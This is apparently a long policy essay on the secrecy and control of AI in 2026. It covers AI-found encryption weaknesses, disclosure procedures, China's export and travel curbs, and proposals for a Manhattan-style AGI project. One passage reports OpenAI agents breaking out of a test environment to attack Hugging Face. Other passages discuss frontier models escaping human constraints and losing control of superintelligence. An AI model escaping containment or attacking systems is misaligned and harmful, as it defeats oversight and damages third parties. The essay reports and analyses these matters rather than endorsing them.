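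The guidance for operators was more revealing than the warning. Operators were to remove several methods widely used on websites and in cryptocurrencies, but could use 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the resulting guesses. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, inferred from the list that the secret might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusted that one such curve was "broken", in the cryptographers' sense. These clues are not proof. None of the listed methods had approval for national security systems, and the NSA had dropped 256-bit curves from its approved list in 2015, long before any AI could have found such a flaw.

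The warning gave defenders too little information. Some confused the secret discovery with the lattice papers of two days earlier, and Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat* presented the warning as a response to those papers. The mistake could do harm, because administrators who think lattices are the weak point will hesitate to install the lattice-based standards that the NSA wants. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian encryption standards, could have corrected it. Soghoian found that in its one statement, late on December 3, NIST affirmed its confidence in the post-quantum standards but named no vulnerable algorithm and did not seem to address the private disclosures.

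*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin fell sharply that week while shares in cybersecurity companies rose. The title comes from a US official who also assured people they did not need to hoard food. Soghoian worries more that a hurried migration would take important systems down, because there would be as much to replace as before the year 2000 but without the years of planning and testing.

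Clement Delangue, who runs the AI platform Hugging Face, reached the opposite conclusion from the companies. He argued in News' *Hugging Face CEO calls AI encryption warning risky, scary* (2026) that defenders need openness to adapt, and that two companies should not be able to create such a risk for the whole world. Anthropic and OpenAI cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

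The strongest evidence for Goldwasser's view is that two rival companies independently found weaknesses within months of each other. The gap was four years between Cocks and the MIT scientists, and 16 between IBM and Biham and Shamir. If AI makes rediscovery this quick, secrecy delays rivals for much less time than it used to. Research at full speed may still be unsafe, because a spy can steal a written attack. A rival without comparable models might need years to find an attack that it could copy in an afternoon.

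Officials would have struck a better compromise by naming the affected algorithms and keeping the method secret. Revealing that an attack existed had already done most of the harm, and guesses had narrowed the list of likely algorithms. A hospital that knew elliptic curves were the problem could have replaced those first. Officials might answer that a wrong guess keeps rivals searching in the wrong place, but a well-funded agency can investigate two possibilities at once, and a hospital's computer department cannot.

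### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

US agencies face a similar choice when they find a software flaw unknown to its maker. They can tell the maker, who will repair it, or keep the flaw secret and use it to break into foreign computers. Officials decide through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Public interest in this process grew after April 2014, when researchers revealed Heartbleed, a bug in a popular encryption library that let attackers read passwords from a server's memory. Soghoian recalls that Bloomberg, citing two anonymous sources, reported that the NSA had known of the bug for at least two years. The NSA denied the report.

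The White House published the charter of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process in November 2017. An agency that learns of a new security flaw submits it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs. Other agencies have five working days to say whether they have an interest. A board from about ten departments and agencies, including the Treasury, Commerce, Homeland Security and the CIA, then considers whether to disclose the flaw. It weighs how many people depend on the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how useful the flaw is for spying and how likely others are to find it. If the members cannot agree, they vote, and the losing side can appeal to the National Security Council. The government normally tells the maker about a flaw within seven working days of deciding to disclose it. Each year it reconsiders the flaws it has kept secret.

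According to the charter, disclosing a flaw is right in the vast majority of cases. Soghoian thinks the process tilts towards secrecy. The published figures don't show whether he is right, because the government reported that it disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, ten of which it had earlier decided to keep, but did not report how many it still held.

The process fits the December findings badly because it was designed for products whose makers can issue a fix. No maker can fix a flaw in the mathematics of elliptic curves. The method has to be replaced in billions of devices, some of which cannot accept an update. Soghoian doubts that the process covers attacks on mathematics at all. The GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse is no better suited, because it also deals with flaws that someone can patch.

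The process is also designed for secrets that the government controls. Here the companies found the flaws, could have published them, and had competitors who might find them next. An agency that learns of a flaw from a company might still have to submit it, but the charter makes exceptions for information held under confidentiality agreements, and AI companies usually share their findings this way. The public cannot find out whether any board considered the December findings.

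Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses and was using them. The agency employs a great many mathematicians, and the IBM case shows that it can keep such knowledge secret for 16 years. But there is no direct evidence that it knew, and an agency exploiting the weaknesses would have had a reason to resist a public warning. Yet VandeHei reports that the NSA issued its warning sooner than even the companies expected. If the agency did know, organisations lost years in which they could have migrated calmly. Soghoian argues that people outside the intelligence agencies should take part in any decision to keep such a secret.

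### Who decided, and on what authority

The companies decided what to withhold, and the government decided when to warn the public. The companies restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop attacks on common encryption. The two sides worked out the contents of the warning together, and Anthropic and OpenAI describe "close consultation on what to disclose and when".

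Officials cited no law that gave them a say. The government cannot classify findings that companies made with their own money, though the NSA can classify its own assessment of them. The Invention Secrecy Act applies only to patent applications, and a company does not need to patent an attack it does not intend to sell. Export rules cover some tools for defeating encryption but exempt most published research. If either company had insisted on publishing the method, the government would probably have had to ask a court for an order blocking publication, as it did with the hydrogen bomb article.

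It never came to that because the companies cooperated. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who also leads the administration's task force on advanced AI, said they had promised this restraint in a "historic White House Accord". Caputo and colleagues report that the White House circulated Clayton's statement along with the companies' statements. The companies had their own reasons to agree, since they use the same encryption as everyone else and a leaked attack would have invited regulation. They had also seen the government take Anthropic's newest models off the market in June.

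The arrangement resembles the voluntary review of 1981, with the NSA asking and researchers free to refuse. But academics in the 1980s wanted to publish, and a disagreement could go to a committee with outside members. In 2026 the researchers work for companies that can gain from silence. As Soghoian understands it, the outside cryptographers whom they or officials consulted have sworn secrecy and risk losing access if they speak. Anthropic had handled its lattice papers better, letting an independent panel judge the severity of the findings and publish its verdict. The same panel could have assessed the hidden attack and reported only how much computing the attack needs.

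The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) notes that the agencies promised to keep working with Congress, industry and the public, and to give critical infrastructure providers the information they need. The agencies gave no date for disclosing the remaining details. Scientists will need those details even after everyone has replaced the old encryption, to judge whether the replacement is sound.

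## China's controls on AI researchers and models

While American officials spent 2026 trying to control AI models and findings, Chinese officials began by telling AI researchers which trips to avoid, and then which trips needed permission. They turned to the models only in the summer. Beijing has published some of these measures, but outsiders know of others only through unnamed sources.

### Permission to travel

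In March 2025 Chinese authorities reportedly advised leading AI founders and researchers not to visit the United States, but did not ban them from going. The Wall Street Journal first made the advice public. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission* lists fear of data leaks, technology theft and the poaching of staff as the reported reasons. Earlier that year the Chinese company DeepSeek had released its R1 model, which attracted users abroad because of its low price.

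The next step is much better documented because it was a formal decision about a named deal. In December 2025 the American company Meta agreed to buy Manus, which had started in China and moved to Singapore. Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. In April 2026, after a security review, China's state planning agency ordered Meta to undo the $2 billion purchase. The Financial Times reported that the authorities had barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China while they investigated.

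In May Bloomberg reported that some AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval before travelling abroad. The story, which the Straits Times carried as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, relies on unnamed people who said that agencies had informed a mix of founders, researchers and executives. Some engineers already had to report their travel plans, but did not necessarily need approval. China has long restricted the travel of nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state firms. Officials have now extended restrictions to private companies, choosing people for their importance to the country, not just for their rank or employer.

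In September the controls reached families. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), another Bloomberg story with unnamed sources, reports that spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives must get approval even for short trips. The sources said the aim was to keep know-how from flowing to the United States. A family that stays at home also gives a travelling executive a strong reason to come back, though nobody quoted in the story said so. The approval list is known only from these sources, but separate legal rules on exit bans took effect on September 15. They apply to cases ranging from criminal investigations to possible breaches of industrial and technological security.

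The American deemed-export rule restricts sharing know-how with foreigners in the United States, while China's curbs stop citizens from taking it abroad. Neither would stop a hacker from copying a model's weights. China's curbs may drive away the people they are meant to keep, because ambitious engineers can leave before they become important enough to be restricted.

Bloomberg could not establish how many people the curbs cover or how senior they are, and the industry ministry did not answer its questions. Other outlets repeated the story, which makes it look better confirmed than it is. The Decoder's article, for example, relies on Bloomberg's. Researchers' absence from foreign conferences would not be conclusive evidence either, because they may have lacked a Chinese permit, an American visa or any wish to go. The missing physics papers that Flyorov noticed in 1942 also had more than one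 possible explanation.

### From private talks to a published draft

According to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, by early July the Commerce Ministry had held meetings with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones. The report cites three people familiar with the meetings, who all gave this account. Two said the limits might cover both closed and open models, and two said they might apply only to future models. Only one described a proposal to make any leak or theft of private AI technology an offence under the national security law.

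Two weeks later the Financial Times reported related discussions. According to Capacity's *China considers export controls on AI*, the ministry had talked to companies about limiting foreign downloads of model weights and transfers of training data abroad. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* adds that the measures might be added to the next revision of China's export catalogue, which lists technologies that companies may export only with a licence or not at all.

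Outsiders could later check what the unnamed sources had said, which is rarely possible. On October 16 the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI. It would ban exports of 14 and require licences for the other 26. The sources were right about the subject and the legal tool, though the draft is less strict on open models than the July reports suggested.

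The export bans cover technology for AI that writes and alters malicious code on its own. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, also lists bans on the core technology of models trained on key sensitive state data and on agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. AI that helps people find software flaws requires an export licence.

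China may already have dangerous cyber models that it is withholding, but the October draft is a rule about future exports and is not evidence of them. Some coverage implied that such models existed. The Russian site SecurityLab ran the story under a headline about Beijing hiding its best cybersecurity work from the world, but the article describes the draft and identifies no model that a Chinese developer has withheld.

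### How the law reaches a private company's model

Draft Chinese rules would require a Chinese company to get a licence before sending a large model's core technology abroad, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) in the newsletter ChinaTalk. The rules would apply to models that cross any one of three thresholds: 10²⁶ training operations, two trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), or a place among the world's top ten. Core technology includes the weights, source code, architecture and training methods.

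The first threshold copies a figure from Biden's revoked order, and no released Chinese model seems to have reached it. An outside estimate cited by ChinaTalk puts the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The second threshold fits Chinese models better, because many of them use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the model is used for any given word. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, according to its name, has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion, or about 4 percent, are active at a time. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token, a fragment of text. Training a model of this size on 35 trillion tokens would therefore take about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the first threshold. The model would still pass the second threshold because of its total size.

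The third threshold is the loosest. A model counts if mainstream testers or large platforms rank it in the top ten for overall performance, use, safety, training efficiency or other measures. The draft does not name the testers. A modest but popular model could therefore need a licence, and its developer might find out only after release. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg story, describes a narrower rule that also requires the model to have been trained on "important data". China's internet regulator defines that term broadly, which leaves officials much discretion.

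Under the draft, a company exports a model when restricted technology moves from China to another country. According to the Commerce Ministry's published answers (2026), installing a restricted model abroad is an export, but serving foreign customers through an app, a website or a programming interface is not. In his June letter to Anthropic, Lutnick took the opposite position on remote access. If each government applied its own rule to comparable chatbots, a user in Canada could lose access to the American one but keep the Chinese one.

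An interim rule in force since October 16 requires companies to register exports of the listed technologies with the ministry, including deals already in progress on that date. The ministry cites the Foreign Trade Law as its authority. ChinaTalk found no such interim rule in earlier revisions of the catalogue. Companies must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. The registration requirement also covers changes that put the owner of a Chinese technology under foreign control, as Meta's purchase of Manus did.

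China's Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, defines a state secret as information that bears on national security and interests and has been marked secret through a formal procedure. It lists science and technology among the fields it covers and, unlike the American classification order, does not require the government to own or control the information. Officials could therefore, in principle, mark a private company's model weights or training methods as secret. Staff who handled them would then need approval to go abroad, because the law requires this of people whose jobs involve state secrets. This might explain the travel approvals described in press reports, but none of the reports gives their legal basis.

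The clearest visible link between state secrecy and AI exports is a field for the technology's secrecy grade on the new registration form. The July proposal about leaks is a hint that most private models are not state secrets now, because officials would have had little reason to discuss a new offence if leaking any advanced model were already a crime.

The Chinese draft is more open than the American review about its thresholds. Chinese developers can read them and could send the ministry comments until November 15, whereas the NSA's threshold is classified. But companies can't tell from the thresholds how officials will decide their applications, and China has published no criteria for the list of people who need travel approval.

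### What closing the models would cost China

Most of China's leading AI companies publish their models' weights, but usually not their training data or training code. ChinaTalk credits publishing weights with winning these companies trust, brand recognition and users around the world, at some cost in revenue. A foreign company can download a model, adapt it and run it on its own machines without sending data to China. If Beijing stopped the downloads, the company would have to send its requests to a Chinese-run service, and banks, hospitals and governments would be the first to refuse.

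Chinese developers would also lose the outside programmers who build tools on their models. Attracting such programmers is a main way for a latecomer to compete with richer American companies. China's diplomats would lose the ministry's argument that Chinese open models help developing countries.

The October draft avoids most of this damage for now. It excludes technology that is already public and gives open releases automatic licences, which the ministry says it will issue almost as soon as a company applies. *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, repeats a claim by an account of the state broadcaster that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered within a week and completed open releases and foreign licensing. State media had reason to reassure developers, so this is weak evidence of how officials would treat a model that worried them.

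Even an automatic licence gives officials an opportunity to refuse. Alibaba plans models of five to ten trillion parameters, so its future flagships would all need a licence. At a roundtable in May, summarised in a journal of the Supreme People's Court, a group of Chinese legal experts proposed a stricter system, though their advice was not policy. Basic open-source tools would require a simple filing, and advanced ones a security review. Developers would have to keep the most sensitive frontier models unpublished or offer them only inside China.

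Closing the models would also hide China's progress from its rivals. American researchers can now download a Chinese model and measure how far behind it is. Without the weights, they could still question the model through an app, but they would have less to examine. If Beijing kept its best models from foreign users, American officials would again have to estimate an adversary's strength from its boasts and electricity use.

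### Did Beijing react to Washington?

The order of events gives only partial support to the idea that each government was answering the other:

| Chinese step | American steps at the time | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Travel advice, March 2025 | Chip export controls already in force | Leaks, theft and poaching (press reports) |
| Manus order, April 2026 | A private purchase by Meta | Loss of technology and talent (press reports) |
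| Travel approvals, May 2026 | Before the June review and export order | Leaks; not necessarily linked to Manus (unnamed sources) |
| Talks on foreign access, reported July 2026 | Within weeks of the June export order | Fear of Anthropic's Mythos (unnamed sources) |
| Families, September 2026 | After the June export order | Outflow of know-how to the US (unnamed sources) |
| Draft catalogue, October 2026 | After the June export order | Keeping AI safe and under control (official statement) |

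The American measures of June 2026 cannot have caused three of the six steps, which came before them. Meta's purchase of Manus probably alarmed Beijing more than any American official did. Chinese companies had also begun to own technology worth stealing. Analysts quoted in the Global Times said that China had gone from relying on imported technology to exporting its own, and needed to update its export-control catalogue to match. When officials added battery technology in July 2025, CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, took the addition as a sign that China was confident it led the world in that field. AI fits the same pattern, so China could have begun guarding it without an American example.

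There is better evidence that Beijing imitated Washington. The Commerce Ministry justified the draft partly by noting that all major economies have export controls, and it used the same computing threshold as Biden's order. Beijing appears to have responded directly to Washington in 2020, when it added algorithms to the catalogue after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business. The ministry says the new draft is routine and "not aimed at any particular country". The text supports this to some extent, since it lets American users keep their apps and, for now, their downloads, which a retaliatory rule would have cut off.

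China also tightened the controls while its relations with the US were improving. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that in September the two governments set up a dialogue and an incident-reporting channel for advanced AI. Trump met President Xi Jinping in November and said the next day that they would set up "joint guardrails" for AI. China's short record of the meeting gives little more detail.

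Fear of Mythos is the strongest argument that China's controls are a reaction to American AI. Two sources told Reuters that Chinese authorities were deeply worried that the model could exploit software flaws and that Washington might use it against China. State media voiced similar concerns, as did Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, who said China needed its own Mythos. Zhou's company sells cybersecurity to the government and would profit from the alarm. AsiaOne reports that Chinese companies are now trying to build their own versions.

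Anthropic had meant Mythos for defenders, but Chinese officials could only read about the model, not test it, and they assumed it might be used for attack. This is close to a textbook security dilemma. American secrecy about who could use the model and on what terms left Beijing to fear the worst, but China responded mainly by pushing to build similar models. Its controls on researchers had started earlier.

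American officials also acted with China in mind, since Lutnick's letter relied on a rule about foreign military intelligence services. But in June they cited Chinese spying and competition as their reasons, not Beijing's travel curbs. US intelligence agencies may know more about how Beijing makes decisions than these press reports show.

### The *Qiushi* essay

Some Chinese writing in 2026 expressed fear of AI regardless of who builds it. On November 16, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance* by Qing Yuan (2026). Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and could even threaten human survival.

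The idea had appeared on the journal's website in July, after OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment to attack Hugging Face. In *Who Takes the Blame If AI Gets Out of Control?*, Zhong Yan (2026) quoted the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that humans lose control of AI. The article also quoted Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who thinks such fears project human behaviour onto machines. It leaned towards Hinton's view and blamed the incident on lax American policy. The November essay, published in the journal itself, described the danger without quoting any sceptics. The *Qiushi* website reprinted the passage on November 27, which suggests the editors still stood by it.

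Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, called the essay the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports this judgement with some cautions. Readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, the essay does not ask anyone to slow down, and some Chinese readers understand the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of intelligence.

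In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) report that, in private conversations, some influential people in China's AI policy community were increasingly worried about frontier risks and interested in slowing development as one response. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in an essay in September, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson described it as "fearmongering". Sheehan and Zhuang think officials' anger was mostly about the essay's attack on the Communist Party and its call for tighter chip controls. Many of the Chinese experts they describe doubted Amodei's motives or whether a slowdown could work, much like their American counterparts.

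The October draft does not show whether Xi's government shares the fear of losing control of AI. The Commerce Ministry said it wanted to keep AI "under human control", but its examples were of criminals or hostile groups misusing the technology. The draft also restricts what leaves China but not what Chinese laboratories build at home, and a government that feared loss of control above all would have to restrict both. Xi's government may be restricting domestic work through instructions to companies that outsiders have not seen.

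The *Qiushi* essay blames unnamed countries for the lack of trust between the major powers, citing their repeated unilateral export controls, but does not mention the controls China had proposed a month before. It also says that governments' conflicting rules on disclosing software flaws delayed the response when vulnerabilities in open-source models hurt companies in dozens of countries. It proposes that governments start by cooperating on less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Under that plan, they would address last the risk that the essay calls more alarming than the others.

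## Proposals for a secret national AI project

Chinese officials restrict what AI companies may export and where some of their staff may travel, but they leave the companies to build the models. In 2024 a former OpenAI employee and a commission that advises the US Congress each described a larger role for the American state, in which a national project modelled on the one that built the atomic bomb would create artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. By December 2026 the US government had announced no such project, though it had set up some parts of one.

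### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on controlling AI systems smarter than people, published *Situational Awareness* on June 4, 2024. The book-length essay predicted AGI as early as 2027, a date that Kannegieter (2024) thought rested on doubtful assumptions. One chapter, *The Project*, forecasts that the government will take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner expected Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure location. The government might contract with the companies, as the Pentagon does with Boeing for warplanes, without having to own them.

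He called this a prediction more than a recommendation, but he plainly preferred it to the alternative. He thought Chinese spies could take a company's algorithms and weights almost at will, and that no private firm could keep out a determined intelligence service. A state project could vet its researchers strictly, monitor them constantly, make them work in rooms built for classified material and limit their freedom to leave.

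He also regarded superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, as a weapon, and thought a chief executive should not control it any more than the nuclear arsenal. He argued that governments have courts, constitutions and officers who refuse illegal orders, whereas the special governance arrangements at AI companies had collapsed at their first test. He was probably thinking of OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within a week.

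Finally, he argued that competing companies will cut corners, whereas a merged project with a clear lead could give up some of that lead for safety, for example by delaying a training run for three months after ambiguous test results. He admitted that he was not confident a government would do this well.

The most concrete argument for a national project is that it would protect against theft, and others share it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a year-long study, describes the leading American laboratories as almost certainly penetrated by Chinese intelligence, but it also warns that a national project would be hard to secure. Governments lose secrets too. Klaus Fuchs spied from inside Los Alamos, and in 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the NSA. Other attackers later used one of them in the WannaCry ransomware. The state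 could probably protect model weights better than a young company can, because it can vet staff and post guards. But it could do both for the existing companies without merging them, and a merged project would put everything a spy wanted in one place.

The argument about time depends on the project having a large lead and knowing it, as in the race models. In Aschenbrenner's example, the researchers are considering a three-month delay when they receive intelligence that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He asks what they should do but doesn't answer.

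### The Commission's recommendation

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission put a similar idea at the top of its annual list of recommendations, asking Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI (*Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations*, 2024). All the commissioners approved the report, according to the *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman* (Cleveland, 2024).

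The recommendation specifies only two actions. Congress would give the executive branch money and authority for multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. It would also direct the Defense Secretary to give the AI industry's supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system for military orders. For example, if a factory that can make 10,000 AI chips a week accepted a DX order for 8,000 of them, it would have 2,000 left that week for all its other customers.

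The text doesn't mention secrecy or safety, or settle who would control the result. In the same list, the Commission wanted US intelligence agencies to assess how far China's "increasing lack of transparency" hampered their ability to notice preparations for war, but it did not discuss how Beijing would interpret a secret American programme. Chinese state media did not treat the proposal as the main news. *US report on China slammed* (Xu and Yang, 2024), a China Daily article, began with the Commission's plans for trade and industry and quoted experts who thought the report made Washington look weak.

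A president might start part of such a project without a new law. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the government control the distribution of scarce supplies and compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defence. Without nationalising any company, officials could take most of the available computing power and in effect stop anyone else from training a frontier model.

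Critics doubted that the state would want such a project. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* notes that armies depend completely on electricity, steel and computing, yet governments remained ordinary customers for all of them because nationalising an industry is expensive and rarely necessary. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that Aschenbrenner's forecast is not neutral and makes the dangerous world he describes more likely. *America's Superintelligence Project* gives this some support by crediting him with bringing the idea of a Manhattan Project for AI into the mainstream. The Commission recommended such a project five months after his essay, though the commissioners may have reached the idea on their own.

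### What exists in 2026

According to Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, most of Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts were holding up by May 2026, but most of his political ones were not. The AI companies had not merged, Congress had not approved trillions of dollars, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act for a national AI project, though his deadline had not yet passed.

On June 5, three days after he ordered the review of frontier models, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in the military and the intelligence agencies. It covers some of the same ground as Aschenbrenner's project but leaves the companies separate:

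| Aschenbrenner's forecast | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Leading companies merge | Agencies must bring in models from several suppliers |
| Researchers work under state vetting | Agencies may help "willing" companies vet their staff |
| Training moves to guarded sites | Officials must plan high-security computing centres, if Congress pays for them |
| One chain of command for superintelligence | Commanders answer for military use, and companies control their own models |

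The memorandum also directs the Director of National Intelligence to give priority to collecting information on foreign AI, including other governments' policies. Better intelligence might prevent another false alarm like the missile gap, but Beijing may see this collection as preparation for theft or sabotage. The Energy Department is to apply AI to national security through its Genesis Mission, which works with private companies.

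Trump ordered a classified annex to the policy on "sensitive national security issues" within 90 days, by September 3. The Biden memorandum that NSPM-11 replaced (White House, 2024) also had a classified annex, which dealt partly with adversaries' use of AI. Outsiders cannot rule out that an annex authorises something like a national project, but nothing in the public text suggests it.

Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, describes a government that depends on technology it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from", which fits the critics' picture of the state as a customer. The government does, however, want to limit its suppliers' control. Under the memorandum, companies must not be able to switch off or secretly alter systems the military relies on, and agencies must end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against the policy. In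 *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz connect these terms to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Nguyen thinks the memorandum leaves open who decides which uses of AI are lawful, and wants Congress to write the limits into law.

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with Biden's policy than the White House admits, and he approves of the rule that commanders must answer for how they use AI. But he doubts that this administration will respect the checks in the memorandum. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), regards the memorandum's promises on civil liberties as lip service. The reporting rules support these doubts, since an agency that exempts a company from the termination rule must tell two White House advisers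 within 30 days, but the memorandum never mentions Congress.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman criticise the case for a race by accepting its advocates' assumptions for the sake of argument. These are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They then ask what a rival government would do under those assumptions.

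Nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because each could retaliate. A superintelligence that could disable a rival's missiles would remove that protection, so if an American project neared completion, China or Russia would have as strong a reason to stop it as the United States had to start it. They might attack data centres or chip factories through hacking or with conventional weapons, and would have to do so before the system worked. They could also spy on the project. If China can steal the research, it keeps pace and the project gives the United States no advantage, but if it can't, it has more reason to attack.

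Katzke and Futerman think a state could race without a serious risk of war if any one of three conditions held, so they do not claim that every successful project needs both secrecy and deception. The first is that its rivals have not grasped what superintelligence would mean, but then there would be no race to win. The second is that the state misleads its rivals about its progress, which would take very strict secrecy. The third is that the rivals think they have a good chance of winning, but then the race must be close, and nobody would have the spare months that Aschenbrenner wanted to use for safety.

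Katzke and Futerman think deception is unlikely to work because a rival can watch construction, electricity use, supply chains and the movements of researchers. They seem right that a project's existence would be hard to hide, but its progress may be easier to hide, since satellite images cannot show which model is being trained inside a data centre. They acknowledge in a footnote that their case would be weaker if developers could spread training across many sites or use much less computing power. A government might therefore be able to hide how far it had got, but a rival that couldn't see its progress could still attack on a false alarm.

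Fear of a rival's project also might not lead to war. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The United States discussed attacking China's nuclear sites before the first Chinese test in 1964 and decided against it. A government would need a rare degree of certainty that superintelligence was both near and decisive before it risked a nuclear war to stop it.

The argument about losing control is more tightly reasoned. To dominate every army and every other AI system, a model would have to improve extremely fast, or rivals would catch up. Fast improvement leaves little time to work out how to control the model, and a race leaves even less. A system able to defeat every army would also threaten the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman claim only that people who believe AI could give a country a decisive advantage should worry more about losing control than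 people who don't. They don't estimate how likely a loss of control is.

In one of their examples, the decision to build superintelligence depends on beliefs about the rival. American officials see a 10 percent chance of losing control if they build it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they hold back. They consider the two outcomes equally bad, so they build. They would hold back if they thought the chance of China building it was 5 percent. Anything that makes China's intentions look worse, including a secret Chinese programme, can therefore lead them to build, and a secret American programme can have the same effect on Beijing.

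They call this a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but races if it expects the other to. In their illustrative numbers, each side gets 10 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table matches these values only if the first number in each pair belongs to the player along the top.) If a state thinks its rival will show restraint with probability p, its expected value is 10p from restraint and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from racing. Restraint is therefore better when p is above one ninth, or about 11 percent.

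That low figure comes from the assumption that winning alone is nearly worthless. If a government instead values winning alone at 9 and mutual racing at 6, restraint is better only when p is above six sevenths, or about 86 percent. An official who thinks engineers will probably keep control of superintelligence will choose values closer to these, and will find the trap much less obvious.

Katzke and Futerman's argument also gives little reason to reject more modest plans. If AI improves gradually, nobody gets a decisive advantage, and a crash programme becomes much less useful and much less dangerous. A government could still have good reason to protect model weights from theft.

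### Congress, whistleblowers and small groups

Even if the United States built a project that neither provoked a war nor lost control of its AI, a few people would still command the most powerful technology in the world. Katzke and Futerman think those few could overpower the rest of the country as easily as they could its enemies. Whether anyone could restrain them would depend on who was allowed to know what they were doing.

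Aschenbrenner recognizes part of the oversight problem. In a footnote, he says that Congress and even the Vice President didn't know about the Manhattan Project, and suggests that the Senate should confirm the new project's leaders. In fact, Henry Stimson briefed a few members of Congress in 1944. Harry Truman's experience better shows how secrecy limited oversight. As a senator, he led a committee that investigated wasteful war spending, but in 1943 he dropped his questions about the Hanford plutonium works at Stimson's request. He got a full account of the bomb only after he became President.

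Wartime secrecy also kept most of Congress from knowing about a commitment to an ally. Aschenbrenner offers the Quebec Agreement of 1943, a secret pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt agreed to share atomic research, as a model for democracies working together on AI. Most members of Congress didn't know about the agreement in 1946, when they passed the Atomic Energy Act and cut Britain off from American atomic research. Senator McMahon, who sponsored the Act, later told Churchill that there would have been no such law if McMahon had seen the agreement.

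A project costing trillions of dollars would be hard to hide from Congress, but most members might learn little beyond its budget. The Secretary of Defense may waive the usual written reports on the department's most sensitive programmes and brief only the senior members of the defence committees. After September 11, 2001, officials told only a handful of legislators about a secret NSA programme that collected Americans' communications without warrants. One of them, Senator Jay Rockefeller, wrote to the Vice President in 2003 that he felt unable to evaluate the programme because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff. Legislators would find an AI project even harder to judge without technical help.

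Employees might notice problems that legislators could not see, but whistleblower law gives them limited help. The main federal statute excludes the intelligence agencies and does not protect anyone who gives classified information to the public. Under a 1998 law, intelligence staff and contractors can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. Later rules forbid retaliation, but a worker who suffers it generally has to appeal within the executive branch and cannot sue.

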